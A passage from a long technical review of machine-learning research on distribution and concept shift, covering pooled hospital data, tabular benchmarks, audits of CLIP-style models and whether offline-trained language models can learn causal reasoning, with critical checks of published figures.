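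Equal disease rates don't guarantee that the hospital becomes irrelevant. Compton and colleagues draw on earlier theory to explain that, when an image only partly reveals its hospital, the hospital and the disease can still be related among patients with similar images. Balancing failed most often for atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung. A classifier could identify the hospital from the networks trained on that label 93% of the time, compared with 99% for the other networks. This fits the explanation, but one label is weak evidence. The study also used only one type of network, one method of balancing and pairs of hospitals, so its percentages may not hold for larger pools.

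In both the X-ray and the robot studies, the inputs reveal where an example came from, so a model can give different answers for different sources. The studies therefore show that merging data can create a shortcut, but they do not test what happens when a model has to average over a hidden cause, as at the kiosks. Changing the mix of data can help so much in these studies because the inputs already contain the signs of disease or the instruction, and the new mix makes that information more useful to the model.

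In *The Data Addition Dilemma*, Shen, Raji and Chen (2024) studied pooling with hospital records instead of images. They predicted deaths in intensive care at 12 American hospitals, using 1,500 patients per hospital for training and 400 for testing. Their main measure was AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived. AUC depends only on how a model ranks patients, so moving the cut-off for calling a patient high-risk doesn't change it.

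Adding training data from a second hospital sometimes helped and sometimes harmed. Data from one hospital raised AUC by 0.08 at another but lowered it by 0.01 at a third. Shen and colleagues then measured how similar two hospitals were by how easily a classifier could tell their patients apart, and tried adding data from the three most similar or the three least similar hospitals. At one hospital, logistic regression had an AUC of 0.842 with local data alone, 0.855 with data added from the three most similar hospitals and 0.826 with data added from the three least similar. At another, a neural network improved slightly even with data from the three least similar hospitals.

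Worst-group accuracy did not always rise and fall with AUC. Adding data from the three most similar hospitals raised it from 0.58 to 0.83 at one hospital but lowered it from 0.75 to 0.50 at the hospital where AUC had improved. Shen and colleagues think small samples are probably the reason. With death rates mostly between 5% and 10%, a test set of 400 patients contains about 20 to 40 deaths, and far fewer in any subgroup. They did not establish why some hospitals' data were harmful. The records may only partly reveal which hospital a patient was in, so the models could have been averaging over unrecorded differences between hospitals as well as using shortcuts.

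### When lower worst-group accuracy is a real harm

Zech and colleagues' result is compatible with Compton and colleagues'. In the invented example, the model's average accuracy over the two hospitals rises from 88% to 91% when it learns to recognise them, but it misses every ill patient at B. Healthy patients are so common at B that classifying more of them correctly outweighs missing the ill ones. The higher average is misleading if missing an illness is worse than a false alarm, as it often is in medicine.

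Some of this harm comes from the cut-off. The model's estimate of 0.30 for a patient at B with a shadow is correct, and doctors who examined everyone above 0.20 would again find 80% of the ill patients. For pneumonia, the median worst-group accuracy in Compton and colleagues' study was 0.16, and a clinic probably wouldn't use such a model without changing the cut-off. The study's percentages therefore don't show how often adding a second hospital's data would harm patients if doctors chose the cut-off carefully.

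Changing the cut-off is not enough if the link between source and illness changes, as when the kiosk owner moved a camera. If hospital B moved its scanner to an emergency department where 30% of patients are ill, the model would still estimate a 0.30 chance of illness for a patient with a shadow, although the correct figure would be 0.77. The estimates can also be wrong from the start if the two collections have different disease rates only because the hospitals chose or labelled their images differently. The model has then learned how the hospitals put their datasets together, and high accuracy on test images from the same collections won't reveal the problem.

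No cut-off would help with the robots. A robot that moves the snack bag when someone asks for the tissue bag has failed, however often the two cameras were paired with the two instructions in training. That pairing is also certain to break in ordinary use, because people can give any instruction in front of either camera.

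## Surveys of tabular data: how common these shifts are

Tabular data are records in rows and columns, such as census returns or hospital admissions. Each row holds only what somebody chose to record, whereas an X-ray can show signs of disease that nobody was looking for. If hidden causes produce concept shift in practice, tables are therefore a likely place to find it. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) noted that researchers had paid little attention to shifts in this kind of data.

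*On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) studies five tabular datasets. Three come from a US Census Bureau survey and are used to predict whether a person earns over $50,000, has moved in the past year or has public health insurance. The other two are used to predict whether a traffic accident causes a long delay and whether a taxi ride takes more than 30 minutes. Most of the domains are US states or, for the taxi data, cities.

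### Splitting a drop in accuracy

Liu and colleagues trained a model in one place, tested it in another, and split the drop in accuracy into a part due to P(X) and a part due to P(Y|X). The difficulty is that P(Y|X) can only be compared for inputs that occur in both places. Their method, called DISDE, therefore uses a shared mix of inputs, which gives most weight to inputs that are common in both. If p(x) and q(x) are how common input x is in the old and new places, its weight s(x) is proportional to

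p(x) × q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

The kiosks show how the split works. A model trained in the sunny town guesses "will buy" for everyone, because even people in other clothes buy more often than not there. In the sunny town 68% of people wear shorts, in the grey town 32% do, and in the shared mix the share comes to 50%. We can then move from one town to the other in steps:

| Clothing as in | Purchase rates as in | Model's error |
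|---|---|---|
| Sunny town | Sunny town | 23% |
| Shared mix | Sunny town | 28% |
| Shared mix | Grey town | 57% |
| Grey town | Grey town | 62% |

Only the purchase rates change between the second and third rows, so the 29-point drop between them is due to the change in P(Y|X). The other 10 points are due to the change in P(X).

Only the weather differs between these towns, but it also affects what people wear, so the method attributes a quarter of the drop to P(X). A large P(X) share is therefore not evidence against a hidden cause.

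Like any test based on accuracy, the method can also miss a concept shift. A model trained in the grey town is right 67% of the time there and 72% in the sunny town, so there is no drop in accuracy for the method to split.

### How often P(Y|X) is to blame

Liu and colleagues selected seven pairs of domains to show a range of shifts. The last column gives R², which measures how well a model's accuracy in the old domain predicts its accuracy in the new one, across 22 training methods with many settings each. An R² of 1 would mean that the two accuracies, plotted against each other, fall exactly on a straight line.

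| Prediction and domains | Drop in points | Share due to P(Y\|X) | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi rides, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Moving house, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| Health insurance, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Accidents, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
| Health insurance, New York, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
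| Income, mostly younger to mostly older Californians | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

They constructed the last pair artificially to get a clear case of covariate shift. In the two pairs where the shift is mainly in P(X), the models that perform best on the source distribution also tend to perform best on the target. Source performance poorly predicts target performance when the shift is mainly in P(Y|X).

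They also looked at all 169 pairs in these seven settings. In 87% of the pairs where accuracy fell by more than 8 points, shifts in P(Y|X) accounted for over half of the drop. Their introduction gives 80%, which matches the total of their counts for a larger set of 22 settings (280 of 350 pairs), but those counts include every drop of more than 5 points. One of the counts must also be wrong, since it lists 31 pairs for a setting with only 13 test states.

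The counts for the three census tasks do not have this problem. Each task has four training states, each tested on 50 domains, which gives 600 pairs. Accuracy fell by more than 5 points in 283 pairs, and concept shift, a change in P(Y|X), accounted for most of the drop in 255 of them. Those 255 are 90% of the pairs with large drops, but only 43% of all pairs.

The accident data gave a mixed result. Models trained on Texas data lost accuracy mainly because P(Y|X) changed, in all 7 cases, but for models trained on Florida or Minnesota data, a change in P(X) was the main reason in 13 of 18 cases. Shifts over time also differed from shifts between places. When models trained on 2010 insurance records lost more than 5 points in later years, the main reason was always a change in P(X), though there were only four such cases.

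Differences between demographic groups seem to matter less. Liu and colleagues took five standard tests, trained a model on the largest group in each (white men, for example) and applied it to the smallest (non-white women). The model did almost as well as the best model for that smaller group, so P(Y|X) was largely the same in both groups.

The evidence for frequent concept shift is therefore strongest for moves between places, and most of it comes from one American survey. Liu and colleagues had no medical data. In August 2025 the same group revised the study as *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, first posted in 2023), which covers eight datasets and 45 methods. Changes in P(Y|X) were still the most common kind of shift, and methods designed for robustness did no better than ordinary ones. But the number of pairs rose only from 169 to 172, so the three new datasets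 probably add very few.

Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*, used every state as a training domain, which gave 2,550 pairs of training and test states for each census task. Their results suggest that severe concept shift is concentrated in a minority of pairs. For health insurance, adapting a model with 32 labelled examples from the new state improved performance by 1.2 points on average, but by 5.4 points in the 500 pairs with the worst concept shift, which account for almost nine tenths of the total gain.

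### Recording a missing variable

Liu and colleagues suspect that tables show so much concept shift because they leave out relevant variables. They tested this on the shift from California to Puerto Rico. They first trained a model on each place's records, giving more weight to the kinds of people found in both, and looked for the people on whom the two models disagreed most. These were mainly college-educated people in fields such as management, business, law and education.

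Such jobs depend on communication, and most people in Puerto Rico mainly speak Spanish. Liu and colleagues therefore added each person's English proficiency, taken from the census survey, to the inputs. This reduced the drop in accuracy from 10.3 points to 2.1, but it didn't noticeably help models trained on California data and applied to South Dakota.

This is good evidence that a missing variable can account for most of a concept shift, but it doesn't show that poor English lowers incomes in Puerto Rico. In California, poor English may be correlated with low pay for other reasons. A model that learned this correlation would predict lower incomes in Puerto Rico, and would be right more often even if the real cause there were the local economy.

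They also tried adding data from the new place, Puerto Rico. Adding 250 records of people like those the two models disagreed about improved accuracy more than adding 250 random ones.

### Why models restricted to causes do worse

Correlations often change between places, which raises the question of whether models should use only the inputs that cause the outcome. Nastl and Hardt (2024) tested this in *Do Causal Predictors Generalize Better to New Domains?*, using 16 tabular tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. For each task, they selected the features with a causal influence on the outcome, then compared models that used only those features with models that used all of them.

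Models that used all the features were always more accurate than models restricted to causes, in both old and new domains. Restricting models to causes also didn't reduce the drop in accuracy between domains. Methods designed for causal learning did no better than ordinary training on the causal features, and algorithms that search for causes automatically either failed to run or chose features that worked no better. The results held when Nastl and Hardt allowed for mistakes in their classification of the features.

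This is consistent with the theory, which guarantees a stable relationship only if the inputs include *all* the causes. But it shows that choosing the known causes from a real table as inputs is a poor way to prepare for a new domain.

Reddy and colleagues repeated the comparison on TableShift tasks with three nested sets of features. The "causal" set is deliberately strict. The "arguably causal" set adds features whose influence is likely but unconfirmed, or may run in both directions. The last set contains everything. Average accuracy in new domains was:

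| Method | Causal | Arguably causal | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 69.9% | 76.7% | 77.0% |
| Neural network, ordinary training | 69.7% | 73.8% | 73.3% |
| Group distributionally robust optimisation | 69.6% | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| IRM | 61.2% | 63.0% | 64.9% |
| V-REx | 56.6% | 63.5% | 63.1% |

XGBoost is an ordinary training method that builds many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before. Reddy and colleagues showed the same accuracy figures in their 2026 conference slides.

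They attribute the pattern to hidden confounders. The extra features act as proxies for causes that nobody recorded, as sunglasses do for the weather. Using all the features instead of only the causal ones raised XGBoost's accuracy by 4.0 points in old domains and 7.1 in new ones, so the drop between domains shrank from 11.3 points to 8.2. We would expect this if the extra features partly made up for unrecorded causes whose distribution had changed.

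But nearly all of that gain came from the arguably causal features, many of which may be real causes that the strict list left out. The remaining features added only 0.3 points for XGBoost and made three of the other methods slightly worse. The table is therefore better evidence against using only a short list of causes than for using features that are not causes.

A feature can also help predict an outcome because the outcome causes it, which requires no hidden cause. If the kiosk records showed who was carrying an ice cream wrapper, that information would predict purchases well in any town without revealing much else about the weather.

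Another possibility is that the tests are too easy. Zuo and Wang cite Salaudeen and colleagues (2025), who argue that many benchmarks favour ERM because the spurious correlations it exploits still hold after the shift. Zuo and Wang's method for dropping unreliable proxies gained little on census income, perhaps because the proxies there rarely failed.

XGBoost may also outperform the neural network for other reasons. *Boosting for Predictive Sufficiency* (Abbavaram, Verma and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same group, lists several existing explanations for why methods like XGBoost do well, including lower variance and better handling of missing variables.

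### Did IRM and V-REx train properly?

The low scores of IRM and V-REx in that table are averages over five randomly chosen settings, so they are weaker evidence against searching for invariant relationships than they appear. In a further comparison on five tasks, Reddy and colleagues tuned the settings using the old domains and ran each model five times. The neural network scored 80.9% in new domains and IRM scored 65.5%.

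The detailed results suggest that IRM learned almost nothing. On the income, food stamps and unemployment tasks, its accuracy was the same to two decimal places in every run, as it would be if the model gave everyone the same answer.

On diabetes, its accuracy in the old domains averaged 42.5%, with a standard deviation of 36.5 points. These numbers are consistent with a model that predicted "no" for everyone in two of five runs (87.3% accuracy) and "yes" for everyone in the other three (12.7%). The results for the new domains fit the same split. Krueger and colleagues had seen networks collapse this way on coloured digits when the penalty took effect too early.

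V-REx was included only in the untuned comparison, where it scored 59.7% in the old domains. Judging from IRM's constant answers, a model that always gave the more common answer would have averaged at least 66%. These results show that IRM and V-REx are hard to use, but they are little evidence of how well an invariant predictor would do on these tasks.

### An impossible amount of concept shift

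Reddy and colleagues also tried to measure the shifts directly. They measured concept shift as I(Y;E|X), the information that the domain gives about the outcome beyond what the inputs give. Their estimates are close to 2 for seven of the eight tasks, about twice the 1-bit limit for yes-or-no outcomes.

*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* describes all its tasks as binary classification, so the 1-bit limit applies to all of them. Switching to nats, the other common unit, does not help, because the limit is then 0.69. Reddy and colleagues mention the 1-bit limit themselves in an appendix.

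For unemployment, the limit is much lower still. Their tuned neural network predicts unemployment correctly about 97% of the time in old domains and 96% in new ones, so the inputs leave only about 0.2 bits of uncertainty. The domain cannot supply more information than that, and the published estimate of 2.01 is far above this limit.

The other columns of their table allow a further check, because the identity that exposes the flaw in their Proposition 4.2 can be rearranged as

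I(Y;E|X) = I(X;E|Y) + I(Y;E) − I(X;E)

| Task | Published concept shift | Value implied by the other columns |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 2.13 | 0.06 |
| Food stamps | 2.12 | 0.05 |
| Income | 2.06 | 0.10 |
| Hospital readmission | 2.03 | 0.08 |
| Unemployment | 2.01 | 0.02 |
| Public health insurance | 1.95 | 0.42 |
| Hypertension | 1.88 | 0.24 |
| ASSISTments (education) | 0.37 | 0.25 |

Even the ranking of the tasks is unreliable. The three tasks with the lowest published values have the three highest implied ones.

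The estimator is the likely cause. Reddy and colleagues' code uses NPEET, a software library whose main methods estimate information from the distances between neighbouring data points. Those methods suit continuous measurements, but labels and domains are categories. The implied values come from the same software, so they may be wrong too.

Reddy and colleagues report that all their estimates differ significantly from zero. But the test only compared estimates from ten random subsets of the same data, so a consistently biased estimator would easily pass it. The table is some evidence that both inputs and outcomes differ between domains, but it can't show how large the concept shift is. The accuracy results don't depend on these estimates.

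### Concept shift without a hidden confounder

Reddy and colleagues take all these shifts as a sign of hidden confounding. They asked the language model GPT-4o what the confounders might be. This gave plausible candidates but no measurements. Liu and colleagues are more careful and call the role of missing variables a conjecture.

One of Reddy and colleagues' examples has a simpler explanation. They note that each US state has its own eligibility rules for food stamps. If two states have identical families but different income limits, a family with a given income may qualify in one state and not the other. P(Y|X) then differs even if the records contain every relevant fact about the families.

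We could call the rule itself a hidden cause, though an unusual one, because it has a single value in each state and a new state may have a rule that none of the training states had. Looking up the income limit would help, but recording more about each family would not.

Differences in labelling can have the same effect. If one hospital counts only patients who already have a diagnosis of diabetes and another tests everyone, the second will record more diabetes among otherwise identical patients. Defining the label the same way at both hospitals would remedy this.

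A more direct test for a hidden cause is to record the suspected variable and see whether the difference in P(Y|X) shrinks. Liu and colleagues did this with English proficiency for two destinations, and it helped for only one.

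## Audits of image-and-text models trained on web data

Image-and-text models learn from pictures and captions collected from the web, often billions of pairs. The best known is CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million pairs in 2021. CLIP lost much less accuracy than earlier models on sketches and on photographs with unusual backgrounds. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues tested five explanations for this in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) and concluded that the main one was CLIP's more varied training data, not the number of examples. However, Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues found in *Quality Not Quantity* (2022) that mixing two web sources made a model less robust than training on the better source alone, even when the mixture had twice as many pairs.

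Those findings came from tests that may have overstated CLIP's robustness. *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (2024) points out that researchers had typically built such tests around the shortcuts learned by models trained on ImageNet. A model trained on web captions may have learned different shortcuts.

### Adding styles of picture

The most direct evidence on diversity comes from Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*. They trained small CLIP models on photographs plus various mixtures of clip art, infographics, paintings, doodles and sketches, and kept the training sets about equal in size. They then tested each model on sketches of certain kinds of object. All the models had seen photographs of those objects, but only the last one in this table had seen sketches of them:

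| Training data besides photographs | Accuracy on the test sketches |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 19.5% |
| Four other styles, no sketches | 30.1% |
| Four other styles, and sketches of some other objects among the possible answers | 28.1% |
| Four other styles, and sketches of objects that were not possible answers | 36.9% |
| Four other styles, and sketches of all the possible answers | 44.3% |

Adding four styles raised accuracy by over 10 points, although none of them was the test style. This is good evidence that diversity can help when the training set stays the same size.

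The third row is more surprising, because adding some sketches made the model slightly worse at recognising others. Kempf and colleagues suggest that it learned a new shortcut. If every sketch in training shows one of a few kinds of object, a model can learn to expect only those kinds in sketches. Adding sketches of unrelated objects instead prevented the decline, much as a third object filmed by both cameras helped the robots. These sketches came from a different collection, which may explain part of the improvement.

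Training on more styles did not always help. Models trained on every style except quick doodles still failed on doodles. Kempf and colleagues attribute this to doodles sharing too few features with other pictures.

### An audit of 194 public models

Kempf and colleagues' training sets were far smaller than those of the leading models. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, July 2026) audits 194 models that anyone can download. They have between 63 million and 3.6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and their training sets contain between 13 million and 12.8 billion image-text pairs.

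Sarridis and colleagues audited the models without training them further. To classify a picture, a model compares it with several descriptions, such as "a photo of a jeep car", and chooses the closest match. The researchers used ImageNet to measure general accuracy and two other tests to look for shortcuts.

In the first of these, CelebA, the task is to predict whether a celebrity in a photograph has blond hair. A model could use gender as a shortcut, because blond men are rare in the collection. Hair colour and gender together give four groups, and accuracy is typically lowest for blond men.

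The second, UrbanCars, tests whether a model can classify a car as a city type (compact, sports car or sedan) or a country type (truck, jeep or pickup). Each image is a composite of a car, a city or country background, and a second object typical of the city or the country, such as a traffic light or a cow. Two types of car, two backgrounds and two types of object give eight groups. To do well in all of them, a model has to classify a jeep as a country type even when it is on a city street beside a traffic light.

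Sarridis and colleagues ranked the models by size and by score, and calculated how closely the rankings agreed. A correlation of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relationship:

| | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA worst group | UrbanCars worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Size of training set | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

Larger models were better at recognising objects in general, but hardly better in their worst group on UrbanCars. General accuracy was also a poor guide to performance on UrbanCars. Three models that scored between 83% and 85% on ImageNet scored 31%, 74% and 86% on UrbanCars.

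The figure of 0.05 depends partly on the wording of the descriptions. When Sarridis and colleagues repeated the test with 80 different phrasings, the correlation with parameters rose to 0.19 and the correlation with training data to 0.49. A correlation of 0.19 is weak, but in a sample of this size it is unlikely to be due to chance. The safer conclusion is that larger models help much less on UrbanCars than on ImageNet.

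### Larger models with the same training data

Larger models are often trained on more data, so the audit also compared 26 pairs of models from the same family that differed in size but had the same training data and image settings. The larger model was better on ImageNet in 25 pairs, by an average of 2.6 points over all the pairs. On UrbanCars, it was better in 12 pairs and worse in 13, with an average loss of 4.2 points.

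The average loss comes entirely from the nine pairs in Google's SigLIP and SigLIP2 families, where the larger model lost 14.9 points on average. In the other 17 pairs, the larger model gained 1.5 points on average. The audit therefore shows that a larger model can be much worse than a smaller one, but not that larger models are generally worse.

The results also vary irregularly with model size. Four CLIP models of increasing size, all trained on the same two billion pairs, scored 73%, 49%, 70% and 78%. Most of the published UrbanCars scores are multiples of 0.8%, which suggests about 125 pictures per group. If so, chance could move a score by about 4 points, which is too little to explain the 24-point drop from the first model to the second.

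One possible reason is that worst-group accuracy also falls when a model favours one answer. Suppose a model ignores the background and the second object, but favours "country" and so gets only half of the city cars right. Its worst-group accuracy is at most 50%, even though it uses neither shortcut. A small change in how well the word "jeep" matches pictures of cars in general could have this effect.

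Breaking the results down by group gives better evidence about shortcuts. The correlation between model size and accuracy was 0.52 when the background and the object both matched the car, but only 0.16 when both conflicted with it. The correlation between training set size and accuracy was nearly the same in both cases, at 0.53 and 0.54. Larger models thus seem to be better at using the surroundings, while models trained on more data tended to recognize cars better even when the surroundings were misleading.

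### What the audit shows about data

The correlation with training data is evidence against the claim that more data never helps, but it is compatible with Kirk and Krueger's more modest argument that more data does not necessarily remove a spurious correlation. Even the best of the 194 models got 14% of pictures wrong in its worst UrbanCars group.

The correlation doesn't establish that the extra data caused the improvement. Public models differ in many ways at once, and those with more data also tend to be newer and to use better training methods. Averages for one family of datasets, all drawn from the same unfiltered web pool, suggest that size helps only up to a point:

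| Pairs in the training set | ImageNet accuracy | UrbanCars worst group |
|---|---|---|
| 13 million | 4% | 21% |
| 128 million | 24% | 41% |
| 1 billion | 54% | 62% |
| 12.8 billion | 75% | 61% |

Models trained on the smallest set could recognise very little, so much of the early gain on UrbanCars may reflect a general improvement in recognition. Between the last two rows, ImageNet accuracy rose by another 21 points, but results on UrbanCars did not improve. The figures are averages over different models, so the comparison is rough.

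Sarridis and colleagues also did not measure diversity. They recorded how many pairs each dataset had and whether it was filtered, but not how many websites, countries or styles of picture it covered. A dataset of ten billion pairs probably covers more of these than one of ten million, but filtering can make a dataset either more or less varied.

### Did curation produce a 25-point gain?

Models trained on DFNDR-2B, a curated dataset, averaged 78.7% on UrbanCars, while models trained on CommonCrawl-2.5B, a dataset of similar size that the audit describes as unfiltered, averaged 54.1%. Sarridis and colleagues attribute the 25-point gap to "curation alone", meaning the selection of which pairs to keep, but there are several reasons to doubt that explanation.

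In *MobileCLIP2*, Faghri, Vasu and colleagues (2025) made DFNDR-2B by adding five computer-written captions per picture and the outputs of two existing models to DFN-2B, a filtered dataset. They then trained their own models entirely to imitate those two "teachers", a method called distillation. Models trained on plain DFN-2B averaged only 62.8% on UrbanCars, so about 16 of the 25 points separate DFNDR-2B from DFN-2B, even though both have the same underlying selection of image-text pairs.

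Distillation is not a sufficient explanation either. The earlier MobileCLIP models also learned from two teachers and computer-written captions, but averaged just 60.6%. Faghri and colleagues changed the teachers, the captions and the underlying data for the new models. The audit can't separate the effects of these changes, and the network designs differ too.

The other side of the comparison is also doubtful, because CommonCrawl-2.5B was probably curated. In *Demystifying CLIP Data*, Xu, Xie and colleagues describe MetaCLIP, an algorithm for selecting image-text pairs from Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. They used it to make sets of 400 million and 2.5 billion pairs, and released models trained on them through OpenCLIP, the library from which the audit took its models. One of these models has "fullcc2.5b" in its name. The audit covers nearly every model in the library,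 but its list of datasets has no MetaCLIP set that matches this model. The most likely explanation is that the set is listed as CommonCrawl-2.5B.

Model size affects the gap too. Of the five sizes of model trained on CommonCrawl-2.5B, the two smallest scored 69% and 71% in the audit, and the three larger ones scored 48%, 27% and 56%. None of Faghri and colleagues' models is much bigger than the smallest of those three. DFNDR-2B's advantage shrinks to 8 or 9 points if it is compared with only the two smallest models.

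Other comparisons in the audit don't consistently show that curation helps. Filtered and unfiltered sets of about a billion pairs from the same web pool both averaged 62.0% on UrbanCars, although the filtered set did far better on ImageNet and CelebA. Another curated set, MetaCLIP2-2.5B, averaged 49.7%. The choice of training data may well have a large effect on UrbanCars scores, but the audit doesn't show that curation raises them by 25 points.

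### Training on many kinds of misleading picture

CelebA and UrbanCars each test one or two shortcuts that researchers chose in advance. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) instead looked for shortcuts in the mistakes of chatbots that answer questions about pictures. They started with 11,225 questions that OpenAI's GPT-4o had got wrong. GPT-4o and then human reviewers picked out the errors that a misleading feature could explain. In one example, a picture shows someone holding an umbrella in sunshine, and a model says it is raining.

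To check each explanation, they generated ten pictures with the misleading feature and ten without it. They kept the question if the feature lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 percentage points or more. This left 124 kinds of spurious correlation, each with one real picture and ten synthetic ones.

None of the 15 models that Yang and colleagues tested, all from 2025 or earlier, scored above 35% on the real pictures, where random guessing would score 41%. These scores overstate the models' weakness because the team chose questions with a tempting wrong answer. On ordinary questions from the same sources, the models scored between 68% and 85%.

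They then trained two models further on some kinds of spurious correlation and tested them on others:

| Further training on | Llama, unseen kinds | Llama, ordinary questions | Qwen, unseen kinds | Qwen, ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 41.6% | 73.4% | 35.2% | 81.2% |
| Real misleading pictures | 59.2% | 66.5% | 45.6% | 81.4% |
| Synthetic misleading pictures | 80.0% | 56.8% | 78.4% | 67.2% |
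| Synthetic misleading pictures and ordinary ones | 71.2% | 64.7% | 64.8% | 74.5% |

Training on synthetic pictures roughly doubled accuracy on unseen kinds of correlation but lowered both models' accuracy on ordinary questions by at least 14 points. In another experiment, Yang and colleagues kept the size of the training set fixed and replaced ordinary questions with more and more kinds of misleading picture. Accuracy on unseen kinds rose and accuracy on ordinary questions fell.

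Yang and colleagues conclude that the models learned to use the whole scene, and that some of their earlier accuracy on ordinary pictures came from shortcuts. The models may instead have learned a new shortcut, which is to reject the obvious answer. That rule works on misleading pictures of every kind but fails on ordinary ones, where an umbrella usually does mean rain. The last experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, because adding more kinds of misleading picture also raised the share of questions whose obvious answer was wrong. A test of diversity would keep that share fixed and vary only the number of kinds.

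However, Qwen lost nothing on ordinary questions, so the loss isn't inevitable. It also gained 10 points on unseen kinds from the real pictures, though this gain is uncertain because the test had only about 25 real pictures.

### Visible shortcuts and hidden causes

In all these tests, unlike at the kiosks, the picture shows the correct answer. The street doesn't change whether a car is a jeep, and a picture of an umbrella in sunshine shows the sunshine too. Given the whole picture, the probability that the car is a country type is the same in every group. A model could therefore score 100% in all eight UrbanCars groups by relying on the car.

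Diverse data should correct visible shortcuts more easily than hidden causes, because pictures of jeeps in cities can train a model to rely on the car instead of the background. Models trained on web data still fail in some cases on UrbanCars and SpuriVerse, so web data has not fully solved even this easier problem. Success on these tests, however, would not have shown that hidden causes are harmless.

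A test for a hidden cause would need pictures whose correct description depends on something outside the picture. For example, Americans might caption a photograph of a small, round, crumbly bread "biscuit", while British people might caption it "scone". The hidden cause is where the writer lives. If American websites supply 80% of such photographs, a model that predicts captions will learn to favour "biscuit" four to one, and will usually choose the wrong word for a British reader. As at the kiosks, adding Canadian or Australian websites would only change the proportions. The model could do better if the reader mentioned being in Britain.

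## Language models: the 2022 forecast and the evidence since

In 2022, many researchers expected that developers could build very capable AI mainly by training ever larger networks on ever larger fixed datasets. This training is *offline*, meaning that the model's actions do not affect which data it sees. Supporters hoped the resulting systems would be highly competent, understand human concepts and reason with them.

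Kirk and Krueger forecast that causal confusion would probably prevent such systems from reasoning with human concepts. They thought it somewhat less likely to prevent understanding and less likely still to prevent competence, though they took even that risk seriously. They therefore expected it to cause more trouble for alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people intend, than for capabilities. A system could be very good at its tasks while misjudging what causes what.

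### From predicting to acting

The formal argument about pooled data concerns predictions, but the forecast also covers actions. Kirk and Krueger thought a model that makes decisions would very likely face situations missing from its training data, because its own actions would create them, as the handout of free shorts did.

This can happen even when a model only writes text. Suppose a model learns from doctors' notes that leave out a test result. Half of the patients test positive, and doctors prescribe a certain drug to 90% of those patients and 10% of the others, so 90% of the patients who get the drug have tested positive. The model can't see the test result, so if it imitates the notes it will prescribe the drug to half of its patients more or less at random. It will then continue each of those notes as if the patient had a 90% chance of a positive test, when the true chance is 50%.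 The model is wrongly treating its own prescription as evidence about the test, as a doctor's would be. Kirk and Krueger cite earlier research that calls such errors "delusions".

### Can a model learn about causes by reading?

The main objection in the comments was that text contains much more than records of who wore shorts and who bought ice cream, including statements about causes, such as that the moon causes tides, and general principles, such as that correlation is not causation. One commenter argued that a model trained to predict text would have to learn both, and might then make reasonable guesses even about what would happen if a model like itself started acting in the world. The commenter added that people learn most of their science from books, without running the experiments themselves.

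At the kiosks, this would help with advice more than with forecasts. The owner could get the advice not to give shorts away from a model trained on text about why people wear them, even if nobody recorded the weather. But general knowledge about sunshine doesn't include the weather in a particular town, so it wouldn't correct the forecasts there.

One author replied that models would probably learn to imitate human discussions of causality, which would take some causal reasoning, but was less confident that they would learn the underlying ideas robustly with a reasonable amount of scaling. When the commenter pointed out that GPT-3 could solve mathematical word problems it had not been trained on, the author answered that doing well on a particular set of problems is very different from doing mathematics robustly. The author was more optimistic about models that could use external tools, but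 still worried about how they would reason internally.

Neither of them said how wide a range of problems a model would have to solve to count as robust, which makes the disagreement hard to settle. Another commenter suggested that a model could learn both the causal relationships and the spurious correlations, since both help to predict text. This seems likely, so it is important to know which of them the model uses when it has to act.

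### Learning to experiment from records of experiments

A system that can experiment doesn't need to know every cause in advance. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) tested whether a network could learn from records alone how to experiment. They trained it to imitate an expert in a simulated world with five variables, A to E, whose causal links changed between episodes. The expert first changed each variable in turn to see its effects, then used the results to make a chosen variable as large as possible.

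In the training records, D never affected E, even indirectly, but in the test episodes the strongest influence on E came through D. The network still carried out the experiments, used the new link and earned close to the maximum reward. Its choices were closer to the expert's than to those of rules of thumb or strategies based on correlations. It had to experiment during the test, because watching the variables without changing them was not enough.

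Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters trained only to predict the next word. The model had to change objects and see which choices were rewarded, to find out whether colour, shape or texture determined the reward. Its prompt contained four worked examples in which the answer was always one of two features, and the answer in the test was the third. Chinchilla succeeded only when the examples included explanations or written reasoning, and it was most reliable with both. The researchers also helped the model by selecting examples that worked well for the two familiar features.

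This result bears directly on the forecast because Chinchilla was not trained by acting. It shows that offline training can produce a model that applies a causal strategy to a new case. At the kiosks, such a model could suggest a randomised trial of free shorts. However, many decisions don't allow a trial. For example, no hospital would send randomly chosen asthma patients home to test whether intensive care had been keeping them alive.

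The training data for the five-variable world were also unusually informative. They included experiments, and as Lampinen and colleagues point out, experimental results are still experimental when somebody else reads about them. The expert discovered the causal links during the recorded episode, so the network was given everything the expert had used. The doctors' notes are different, because the doctors saw a test result that the model was not given.

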